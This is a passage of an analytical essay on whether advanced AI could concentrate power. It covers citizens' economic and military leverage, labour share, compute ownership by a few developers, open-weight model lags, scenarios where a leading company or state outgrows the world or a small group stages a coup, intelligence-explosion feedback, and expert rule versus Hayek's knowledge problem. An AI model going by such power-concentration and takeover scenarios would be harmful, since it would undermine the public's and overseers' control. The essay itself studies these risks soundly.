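Weapons can affect how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine take an ancient example from McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so it could arm only a small elite, who dominated the battlefield in chariots. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced chariots, power spread and inequality fell.

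Von Knebel attributes modern democracy more to foreign wars than to revolts at home. States needed large armies, which were easier to raise if leaders extended political rights to the men they were asking to risk their lives. The vote was a credible reward because soldiers could use it to secure benefits after the war. Wars also required higher taxes, which gave people another reason to demand a say in government. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars.

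This theory fits some other countries less well, because a mass army was neither necessary for democracy there nor enough to produce it. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, before it introduced conscription in 1916. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, not after a foreign war. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but became fully democratic at the end of it, when conservatives feared that revolution might spread from Russia and Germany. The German Empire had mass conscription and let all men over 25 vote, but its parliament could not appoint ministers.

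Military service and fear of revolution are hard to separate as causes of democracy, because the same men could serve in the army and revolt against the state. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, army units were in revolt when the old elite gave way to democracy, so the timing alone can't show whether the men's service or the threat of revolution mattered more.

The end of conscription is in some ways a better guide to the future than its beginning. Britain and the United States stopped drafting men decades ago, and neither took away their right to vote. This counts against the idea that people lose rights as soon as the need that produced those rights ends. But both countries still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if those needs ended too.

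### Work, wages and the labour share

All of this matters much less if AI leaves most people's work in demand. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to automate from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. A firm first hires fewer beginners, then stops hiring them, then lays off junior staff, and later replaces managers. A few firms might eventually have no human employees. In 2025 they offered early, limited evidence that AI was starting to shrink groups of junior analysts and cause some layoffs. They also listed reasons the process might be slow or uneven, including regulation, unions, high costs, sceptical managers and the greater difficulty of automating physical work.

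Total employment would be a poor early test of this forecast. If firms begin by hiring fewer beginners, the total could barely change for years, which would fit both the early stages of pyramid replacement and AI mostly helping workers. Employment among young people in the jobs most exposed to AI should change sooner. But firms also cut junior hiring when interest rates rise or sales fall, so researchers would need to compare these jobs with similar, less exposed ones. The forecast's supporters should also say by when they expect total employment to fall, because employment figures can't confirm a forecast that would fit any of them.

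The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a closer measure than wages of how much the economy depends on people's work. It can fall while people get richer. If the economy triples and the labour share drops from 60% to 30%, total pay rises by half, from 60% to 90% of the economy's original size. People could then afford more while the economy and the tax system depended on them less. A falling labour share would therefore be a warning sign that people are losing leverage, even while wages rise, though it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

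Economic models allow for very different outcomes for wages. Drago and Laine cite a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply before recovering. The economist Matthew Barnett, also cited by Drago and Laine, guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and about two in three before 2125. He considers the first figure somewhat low, which reflects his tentative hope that AI will keep complementing human work for a while.

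Drago and Laine also suggest watching government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would take a shift towards Saudi Arabia's pattern, where oil provides about 75% of revenue, as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. Revenue is a sensible measure because it directly tracks a government's dependence on people. But their comparison countries include Norway, an oil-rich democracy, so a change in revenue would not by itself show that a government had stopped responding to its citizens.

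### What people might keep

People who lost their jobs would still have their votes, and past experience suggests that rich democracies are hard to destroy. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development and competition between parties have protected democracies, and that democracies in decline have survived more often than they have broken down. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates from historical data that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low.

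Von Knebel cites a more pessimistic study, in which only a fifth of democracies that began turning towards autocracy avoided breakdown. The estimates may differ because researchers set different thresholds for how large a decline must be to count. More importantly, all of these estimates come from a world in which rich countries needed educated workers. If wealth protected democracy partly for that reason, the protection could weaken even as countries became richer. Researchers can't settle this from the historical record, because no country has yet been rich without needing most of its people.

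Drago and Laine doubt that people could secure an income through voting. They rely on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large falls in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Yet in Acemoglu and Robinson's figures for England and Wales, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901 without any of those disasters. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the fall partly to redistribution after more people gained the vote and partly to a growing number of skilled workers. Voters may therefore be able to do more than Drago and Laine suppose, though automation would remove the equalising effect of skilled work.

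Property could replace wages as a source of income and influence. Someone with a pension fund or a house would still have something to sell or for the state to tax, and a public fund like Norway's could give everyone a share. But many people own very little, so the distribution of income and influence would depend heavily on who owns the AI that replaces workers. Someone must also enforce property and other legal rights. Rich owners would want reliable courts to settle disputes among themselves, and those courts might protect everyone, unless they became too expensive or too biased for others to use.

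People might also keep paying human teachers, carers and performers because they prefer them to machines. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers but governments would no longer have a reason to fund schools. This holds only if voters have already lost their influence, since otherwise parents could use their votes to demand schools even if schooling did not raise tax revenue. A better reply is that many of these jobs provide an income but little leverage, since a strike by musicians, for example, would not stop the food supply.

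Norms may outlast the interests that helped to create them. Acemoglu and Robinson think that women in Britain won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, not because the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution. If so, a large group gained political rights without the leverage that poor men needed, according to the model. The officials, judges and executives of an automated society might likewise think it wrong to ignore the public, and many would have grown up believing this.

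Drago and Laine answer that competition eventually weakens norms that put a society at a disadvantage. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards hierarchy, whatever their earlier values. A state that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind one that reinvested the money. Democracy may itself have benefited from such competition. Von Knebel cites a finding that countries' GDP per person rises by about 20% after they democratise. That advantage could shrink if growth no longer depended on free and educated workers.

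This reply works better over centuries than over decades, and it depends on how much the support would cost. If AI made an economy many times larger, a decent income for everyone might take only a small share of output, and a state could afford it without falling far behind. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might keep people comfortable, but they doubt that this would be stable if people had no power. Even a government that can easily afford to support people needs a reason to do so, and premise 4 is false wherever elections and courts still give it one.

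## Who holds the most capable AI

People who lost their leverage at work would be in a much stronger position if they, or institutions accountable to them, had AI as good as anyone else's. According to Premise 2, they won't, because the most capable AI will stay in few hands. How well this describes late 2026 depends on what one counts. Five companies own most AI chips, about a dozen build models near the frontier, and anyone can download a model roughly as good as the best of several months ago.

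### Chips and the money that buys them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI finds that Google had the most, largely because of chips it designed itself.

These figures convert every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by comparing peak speeds, though real performance varies with the task. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates also leave out smuggled chips and credit some jointly owned data centres to a single company. But only very large errors would change the conclusion that a few companies own most of the compute.

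Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Google and Meta use many of their own for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute the leading developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
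|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together, the five developers had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five therefore had 38% to 51% of it, and OpenAI had 11% to 15%. Concentrated control requires a group that can act as one, which these developers are not, because they are rivals.

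Their share is probably rising, though. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is 20% × (4/3)^t, or about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Recent spending also suggests that their share is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

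Few others can match the spending of the largest data-centre companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts these companies' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives an expected total of nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of which pays for leases and power contracts. Borrowing and investment seem able to fund this spending for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examines Anthropic's expansion, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

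The size of the economy may limit how fast the leading developers can expand their compute. Once they have absorbed most of the existing compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Even fewer companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips, gets about half its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI. This concentration makes it hard for newcomers to get chips, but it also divides control, because TSMC and ASML don't build frontier models and the companies that do can't get chips made without them.

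### Why size helps

Much of the cost of a frontier model comes before anyone uses it. If research and training cost F, and serving each user costs c, then for q users

average cost per user = F/q + c

A developer with more users can therefore charge less for the same model, or spend more on the next one. For example, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports. About half its compute went to research and development, and it has around a billion users, so it spent roughly $8 per user on research compute. A rival with 50 million users would have to spend $160 per user to match it.

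The cost of a single training run, such as the estimated $480 million for Grok-4, is a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, not final training runs.

A follower can spend less than the leader, however, because it can copy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's announcement of the model included a graph showing that it did better when it used more compute to answer, and the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then copied and improved on American training methods for its own model, R1.

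Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen to 40%. Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite having less compute. But the two companies still took about two-thirds of the market, so the change of leader did little to spread the revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

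### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI compares models by combining more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Measuring how long each model leads makes the companies' positions look less stable than they were, because a company can overtake its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. However, the index counts even a tiny improvement as a new lead. Between November 2025 and March 2026 the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice, but the two companies were close to tied. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than 0.3 points, when the uncertainty in each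 score was several points.

The website Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4. A company that wanted to exploit a lead would usually have had at most a few months before a rival caught up.

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Other countries could therefore come to depend on these two states even if companies still compete fiercely.

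### Models that the public can't use

Rankings can also miss a developer's most capable models. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes withhold these models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its database listed Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased in May 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to partners in the Project Glasswing programme and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In June, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, four points ahead of the next model, when nobody could access it.

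A restricted release can be a sensible response to a dangerous capability, but it also lets a company decide who gets a head start. The effect on competition depends on whether rivals do the same, which outsiders can't easily tell. If every developer uses its models privately for three months before releasing them, the public rankings are three months out of date but still show the right gaps. If only the leader does so, its lead is three months longer than it looks.

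### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model had held the lead. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the old leader. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may have widened a little.

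Four months probably understates the lag of open-weight models, because their developers may tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly. Half a year or slightly more is therefore a better guess.

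A model that far behind can still do a great deal, so useful and dangerous capabilities both spread quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

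Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of these rates, work that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in a year and just over $1 in two. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less earlier.

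This kind of dispersal depends on companies continuing to publish their models. If the cost of training near the frontier keeps rising, a developer with little revenue may stop training new models or keep its best one private. Models already published would stay available, but they would fall further behind the frontier each month.

### The same model with unequal compute

Compute can stay concentrated even when models are widely available, because people can copy a model's parameters almost for free but cannot copy the chips that run it. If OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a university, with 1,000, run the same open-weight model, OpenAI can run 1,700 times as many copies. It can also make the model more capable by giving each copy more time or more attempts, which often produces better answers.

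The university may rent its chips from one of OpenAI's suppliers. The large cloud companies offer open-weight models alongside private ones, so customers who rely on these companies have much more choice of model than of data centre.

Cheap access to a good model would help people check a government's claims, get legal advice or notice that someone was manipulating them, but it would help them much less to compete with a company running millions of AI researchers. Falling prices don't remove this difference, because when compute is scarce it goes to whoever can pay most. Axios reports that use is growing faster than costs are falling, and Epoch AI cites an informal estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold.

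Open-weight models therefore weaken premise 2 most where one good adviser is enough, and least where the number of AI workers matters. Premise 2 is already largely true of compute, but no company dominates in capability. A small group could hold control through AI only if some company or state gained a much larger lead than any developer has now, or if several leaders acted together.

### Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world?

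One proposed route to such a lead is economic growth. Suppose an actor produces 25% of world output, about the American share. If it grows at rate g and everyone else at rate h, the ratio of its output to theirs is multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + h) each year. To reach 99% of world output, it must raise that ratio from 1/3 to 99, a 297-fold increase, which takes

t = ln 297 / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]

years. With growth of 30% a year against 3% elsewhere, this is about 24 years. With 100% growth it is about 9. The actor would produce more than half of world output after less than five years in the first case, and less than two in the second.

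The calculation assumes that the difference in growth rates lasts the whole time. A rival with 20% of world output might instead match the leader's growth rate after seven months, the average lag of Chinese AI models, while the remaining countries never do. The leader would then stop gaining on the rival, but both would keep outgrowing the other countries. The leader's share of world output would level off at about 59% if both grow at 30%, and about 65% if both grow at 100%. If every country catches up after seven months, the leader's final share is 28% at the lower growth rate and 33% at the higher one.

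A lead of a few months can still be decisive if growth is fast enough, because its length in months matters less than how many times the leader's economy can double before a rival catches up. A seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as large as an otherwise equal follower if economies double every year, and 128 times as large if they double every month. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, though it acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

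Forethought's own version of the argument uses accelerating growth, in which an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so the largest economy pulls away from any smaller one. Trade weakens this conclusion because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. An isolated country with 25% of world output would fall behind a bloc with the other 75%, which would start out growing three times as fast. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States alone to about 70%.

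Even a leader that large could not become self-sufficient in advanced chips without a large initial loss of productivity. But a country that expected its economy to double within months might accept that loss, or threaten to leave in order to get better terms.

The more serious obstacle is that technology spreads. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. If an American AI system taught German workers to build robots in a German factory, the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would then be in Germany. Stopping this would mean blocking sales that enrich American companies. Forethought thinks stopping the spread would take a large, well-coordinated effort, most plausibly by an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian states, or by a small group that had already staged a coup.

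A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that secrets would leak less once AI systems did all the research, because there would be no human employees to bribe or recruit. This could protect research methods, but foreign buyers could still reverse-engineer robots, and rivals could still make the same discoveries independently.

A single company would find it harder still. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and tries to overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world, which takes nine doublings. If its machines doubled every month, it would need nine months. Forethought initially estimated one doubling a year, in which case the company would have to keep its monopoly for nine years and persuade the government not to intervene. Forethought later judged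 the scenario more plausible, because an AI that had already gone through an intelligence explosion might design machines that multiply much faster.

### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

The case for a lasting lead therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast on the claim that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. But progress may not keep accelerating even if research effort rises rapidly, because discoveries get harder to make.

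In a simple model, each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the research effort AI can supply, but the next doubling takes m times as much work. Without more chips or researchers, each doubling therefore takes m/2 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if m is below 2. If m is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and the times keep shrinking until some other limit is reached. If m is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

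The requirement is stricter if research also needs experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would then produce less than twice as much useful work, so m would have to be even lower. OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments suggests that a shortage of chips would limit research, although better researchers might learn more from each experiment.

AI does a growing amount of work inside the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But usage could rise much faster than the number of useful results. On a test called MirrorCode, AI systems can work alone for weeks to rebuild existing software, and the best score reported by *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026 was 56%. That is impressive engineering, but the existing program gives the AI a target,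 which original research usually lacks.

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index may have sped up. The top score rose by about 12 points in the year to April 2026, to 159, and an undated reading on Globaia puts it at 174. The two scores may not be fully comparable, since Epoch AI periodically recalculates the index. Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that software improvements alone could sustain it, because developers were also multiplying their compute.

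Self-sustaining feedback should also have given the first company to achieve it a growing lead, but up to June 2026 the companies were still overtaking one another by small margins. The feedback was therefore either too weak to produce a lasting lead, or too recent or too well hidden to appear in public results. It could still become stronger later, since m could fall below the threshold as AI takes over more of the research.

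### Signs of change

The clearest sign of greater concentration would be one company leading the others for longer than GPT-4's 352-day lead, by a margin larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The lead would matter more if the company's private models were further ahead than its public ones. Outside evaluators could check this only if they had access to the models before release. A rapid rise in the company's AI capabilities while its compute stayed flat would be the best evidence that AI research had begun to sustain itself.

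Other signs of concentration would be two developers using more than half of the world's compute, or cloud companies refusing to rent chips to competitors of their own AI labs. Either would be a large change from late 2025. Signs of dispersal would include a steady fall in the five largest owners' 71% share of compute, more countries producing frontier models, and open-weight models staying within a few months of the best models on private tests. Lower prices for last year's capabilities would not be enough to show dispersal, since prices could fall while one company kept the best models and most of the chips for itself.

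## Rule by experts

Technocracy is rule by people whose authority rests on expertise rather than on election or consent. In its strong form, experts choose both a society's aims and the means of achieving them. In its weak form, elected politicians choose the aims and experts choose the means. Every modern state works this way in some areas, such as aircraft safety.

In practice, it is hard to choose the means to a goal without also deciding part of the goal. An engineer told to build the best flood defences on a fixed budget has to decide whether to protect the largest number of houses or the villages that flood most often. AI could therefore lead to rule by experts either by giving them enough knowledge to run much more of society or by turning advisers into rulers without any change in the law.

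### The case for expert rule

Defenders of technocracy point out that voters have little reason to study reactor design or monetary policy, since one vote almost never decides an election. Politicians have to be good at winning votes, which is a different skill from understanding reactors. They also face elections every few years, while the benefits of a reservoir or a pension reform may take decades to arrive.

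Central banks are the standard example of protecting a decision from short-term pressure. Before an election, a government can briefly raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people see this coming, they raise wages and prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can't credibly promise restraint, because it will face the same temptation before the next election. It can solve the problem by handing the decision to central bankers, who don't stand for election. Acemoglu and Robinson used the same commitment problem to explain why elites extended the vote, but here the solution takes a decision away from voters.

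The case for rule by experts is strongest when people agree on the aim and can measure the results, as with preventing plane crashes. Experts have no comparable expertise in how heavily to tax inheritance, because people disagree mostly about what is fair. Strong technocracy therefore depends on assuming either that experts know the answer to such questions or that the public has a single long-term interest that experts could discover through study.

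### Three attempts

The American Technocracy movement became famous in the winter of 1932–33, during the Depression. Its leader, Howard Scott, argued that a price system could not distribute what modern machines produced. He wanted engineers to run North America as a single unit, without politicians, and to replace money with certificates for equal shares of the continent's energy. Newspapers soon questioned his credentials and his figures, Columbia University ended its association with his research group, and the movement split. Scott's faction rejected electoral politics, which left it without a realistic route to power. Meanwhile, Roosevelt's New Deal offered voters immediate help.

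The economist Thorstein Veblen suggested in 1921 that engineers could take over by stopping work, since industry could not run without them. He doubted that they would, and they never tried. If advanced AI systems ran industry, whoever directed them could stop production without persuading thousands of engineers to join in.

Soviet central planning went much further. From 1928, planners set output targets in successive five-year plans and tried to match the supply of each major input to the need for it. The system built heavy industry quickly but caused terrible suffering. The Communist Party's leaders, rather than the planners, ruled the country and chose the aims, and Stalin's government put engineers on trial for alleged sabotage.

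The planners also had poor information, partly because of the plan. Managers hid spare capacity because a good year would raise the next year's target, and factories judged by the weight of their output made heavy goods. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to improve planning. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* puts the network's budget at the equivalent of over $1 trillion today and says the authorities refused to pay. Faster computers would not have corrected managers' false reports, though modern sensors and cameras might have caught some of them.

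Independent central banks and appointed governments are more recent examples. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no visible loss of growth. The lower inflation may partly reflect public dislike of inflation, which would have kept it low anyway. Legislatures usually keep the power to rewrite a central bank's mandate.

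In November 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy's parliament accepted a cabinet made up entirely of unelected experts, led by the economist Mario Monti. His government raised the pension age, which elected politicians had been reluctant to do. It needed parliament's support to stay in office, and it lost the support of a major party about a year later. Monti's coalition won only around 10% of the vote in the election that followed.

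Others have wanted experts to control a single dangerous technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on the governance of AI, describes the historian Waqar Zaidi's work on campaigns to put aviation, and later atomic energy, under international organisations. Hopes for an international air force peaked during the Second World War. But governments at the 1944 conference that planned the United Nations agreed only to make national forces available to the new organisation.

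In all these cases someone else controlled the army, the budget or both. Experts would need leverage of their own to rule against the wishes of politicians, and they might get it if a government came to depend on AI systems that only they understood.

### Oligarchs and managers

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that power would pass to a few people even in organisations committed to equality. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied socialist parties, chiefly Germany's Social Democrats. A mass party can't gather all its members for every decision, so it appoints full-time officials. They become skilled at running the party and control its newspapers, funds and information, while most members lack the time or interest to challenge them. The officials then gain a stake in keeping their positions. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

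Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that even democratic organisations come to be ruled by a few leaders, is better described as a strong tendency. *Union Democracy*, a 1956 study by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two parties competed and officers regularly lost elections. AI could weaken or strengthen the tendency. Members could use it to examine the accounts and draft rival proposals, which would reduce the officials' advantage. But leaders could also use it to replace their staff, including those who might have leaked a document or backed a challenger.

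James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) forecast that managers, meaning the people who directed production and government departments, would replace capitalists as the ruling class. Workers would not gain control, because the state would own industry and the managers would control the state. Burnham saw Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and, less fully, the New Deal as moving in this direction.

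Burnham was right that salaried managers would run large companies and that governments would grow. But private ownership survived in the West, and shareholders could still dismiss managers. He also expected Germany to defeat Britain before any attack on the Soviet Union, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union within months of his book's publication. George Orwell complained in 1946 that Burnham tended to predict that whatever was happening would continue.

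Burnham's deeper mistake was to infer that managers would rule because they were indispensable. People who are needed do not always have leverage. If AI can do managers' work, managers are no longer indispensable, and power would move towards whoever owns or commands the AI.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The best-known argument against planning by experts is that they can't know enough. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. But he argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle.

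Hayek argued that sending local knowledge to a central office does not work, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person also needs information about the rest of the economy, which prices summarise. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users use less, though few of them need to know that a mine has closed and nobody has to order them to cut back.

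The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who defended socialist planning, thought that computers had largely answered Hayek's objection to it. According to Cosmos Institute, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, suggested that AI might have changed the debate even if Hayek had been right.

### How AI might help the centre

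Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the most detailed version of this claim in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés, and ask who should own the assets to get the most useful effort from everyone. If the manager can't pass on their local knowledge, the manager should own the café. AI may change this by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process much more of it.

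With N managers, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort. K is the number of sites whose information headquarters can process, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could realise alone. The formula assumes that the managers are alike. Central ownership brings the gain from coordination at only K sites, while local ownership gives every manager the option of realising the share α alone.

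Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from ten of them, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. If headquarters can process information from all 100, coordination only has to make effort just over 20% more valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this growth came before modern AI and had other causes too, so it shows that information technology can help centralise control, but not how far AI will do so.

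Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also spread knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. It could give a restaurant owner the kind of know-how a franchise's headquarters has, such as in marketing and supply chains, so that the owner no longer needed the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at an innovation task. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can spread headquarters' knowledge, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

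Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did. So far, models have spread quickly but compute has not, and a planner coordinating millions of sites would need far more compute than a restaurant owner would.

### From a company to a country

Goldfarb doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism. Walmart plans on a huge scale, but it buys and sells at prices that depend partly on other companies' decisions, and it loses money when its plans are bad. A planner in charge of a whole economy would have no outside prices to learn from.

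Cosmos Institute adds that some knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, and much of the company opposed the idea. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. A planner with good AI could also run experiments, but a single authority would choose them, and people with unpopular ideas could not take those ideas to a rival.

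AI weakens Hayek's argument about collecting knowledge more than his argument about discovering it. A central authority using AI might plan much better than Soviet officials did and still do worse than a market.

Hayek's argument concerns whether planners can use resources well, but a group can have concentrated control while using them badly. Soviet leaders ran an inefficient economy for decades. Inefficiency protects people only if it eventually causes the planners to lose power. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay similarly commented that complete central planning may be impossible, but a state with much better tools could plan far more than it does now and cause significant damage.

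### AI advice in government

Governments have so far used AI mainly to support officials. In Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), a British government spokesperson says that officials use AI tools and that ministers make the final decisions. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI, but one clear red line has been laid down* (2026) reports that Irish departments generally bar AI from writing official documents, but the rules vary. The transport department lets AI write first drafts of some documents, and the enterprise department lets staff use it to support decisions, for which they remain fully responsible. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs or the media* (Hosford, 2026) reported in August that civil servants still could not use AI to generate answers to questions from the media or from TDs, the members of the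 Irish parliament's lower house.

Even so, whoever chooses the options and writes the summaries can gain influence over ministers, as in the earlier case of a government with a single AI supplier. This could be the companies that build the models, the technical teams that configure them by choosing the data and instructions, or the advisers who interpret the results. Voters elect none of these people, although ministers can dismiss some of them. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* asks whether public services are turning into private black boxes.

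The British tool Consult shows where such influence could arise. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. According to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the processing took about two hours and cost £240, and was followed by 22 hours of expert checks. If that is the total working time, it allows about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample rather than every response.

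That may be adequate, since officials also summarise and make mistakes. But whoever sets the number of themes can decide whether 400 people's descriptions of the same polluted river get their own heading or are grouped under "environmental concerns", and the minister would never know there had been a choice.

Turning a goal into a metric can have a larger effect. Suppose parliament tells a health service to cut waiting times. Ninety patients wait 10 weeks and ten wait 50. Plan A cuts the shorter wait to 8 weeks, and plan B cuts the longer one to 30. The median wait is 8 weeks under A and 10 under B, while the mean is 12.2 weeks under A and 12 under B. A system told to reduce the median therefore recommends A, and one told to reduce the mean recommends B. Choosing the metric means deciding which patients matter most, but it may look like a technical setting.

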